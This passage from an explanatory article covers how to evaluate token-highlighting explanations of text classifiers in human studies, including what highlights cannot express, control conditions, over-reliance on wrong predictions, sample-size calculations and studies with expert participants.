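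*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) also found that source evidence helped people judge claims that the AI system was unsure about. When the system's judgment was correct, people who saw search results and selected evidence, but not the judgment, were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 61.5% without assistance. When the judgment was incorrect, the evidence did not make them less accurate. Other kinds of assistance led people to rely on the system too much. These results may not carry over to token-level evidence, because passages from outside sources can add facts that a reader lacked, while highlighting the input can't.

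### What a set of tokens cannot express

Some of these disappointing results may come from the highlighting format rather than the choice of words. Even a correct set of tokens doesn't show how the classifier combines them. If a system highlights "not" and "bad" in "The film is not bad", a reader can't tell whether the classifier treated the phrase as mild praise or counted two negative words.

A set also doesn't show whether each word counted for or against the prediction. Highlighting both "drags" and "superb" in the ten-token review hides that only "superb" supported the positive label. Separate colors for the two directions would solve this, but they can also reveal the label, which is why Lai and Tan left the direction out.

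The evidence for an answer can be that something is missing from the text. One of Hong and Roth's questions was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, but the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine. The correct response was that the passage gave no answer. No token in the passage states this, but a written explanation could state it in one sentence.

Finally, a classifier may use knowledge that isn't in the text. A review that calls a film "the new *Plan 9 from Outer Space*" is damning only to someone who knows that film's reputation as one of the worst ever made. Highlighting the title correctly identifies the evidence but doesn't tell the reader about that reputation.

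Written explanations can express all four, but they can also read well and still be false, so they need their own faithfulness tests. An evaluator who keeps using highlights can add the direction of each word's effect and show a few edited texts with the classifier's new predictions, which would let readers see how the words interact.

### Designing a study

The task should match the intended use. For medical coding, coders could judge, with and without highlights, whether a record supports a suggested code, while the evaluator records their accuracy and time. To test whether highlights help people find faults in the classifier, the evaluator can plant a shortcut in it and ask people to identify the shortcut or predict the resulting mistakes.

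Every study needs one group that sees the label without highlights and another that sees random highlights of the same number and length. *Evaluating self-attention interpretability through human-grounded experimental protocol* (2023) uses a simple version, in which people label texts with words colored by SHAP, LIME, attention or random scores. Highlights can do well on that task by suggesting the correct label, even if the classifier didn't use those words. A stricter control would highlight words that people usually accept as evidence but whose removal barely changes the classifier's prediction.

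Evaluators should report results for correct and incorrect predictions separately, and include enough incorrect ones to measure over-reliance. If the classifier is right 93% of the time, a random sample of 20 texts will contain only one or two mistakes on average. In a simulation study, they should include about as many wrong predictions as right ones and hide the highlights during the test.

Most of these studies were too small to detect modest effects. Suppose people are 60% accurate without highlights, and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70% at the usual 5% significance level. Each group would need about 350 independent judgments. Judgments by the same person are not independent, so the evaluator multiplies that number by

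$$1 + (n - 1)\rho$$

where $n$ is the number of judgments per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. With 20 judgments each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so each group needs about 1,000 judgments, or 50 people. Detecting a rise of only five points would take more than 200 people per group. A pilot study can supply a better estimate of the correlation.

The analysis should also account for differences between texts, since a few easy reviews can give one group an advantage. Arora and colleagues gave different cohorts different test reviews and used a mixed-effects regression to separate the effect of the highlights from that of the cohort. The whole study cost about $4,000.

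Experts are harder to recruit, so a study with lawyers or doctors will usually have few participants. In such a study, it is better to have at least two experts judge every case, without knowing which rationales came from a person, and to spend the remaining budget on more cases. The cases should include some the classifier got wrong, because the failure that matters most in practice is a rationale that convinces an expert of a false conclusion.
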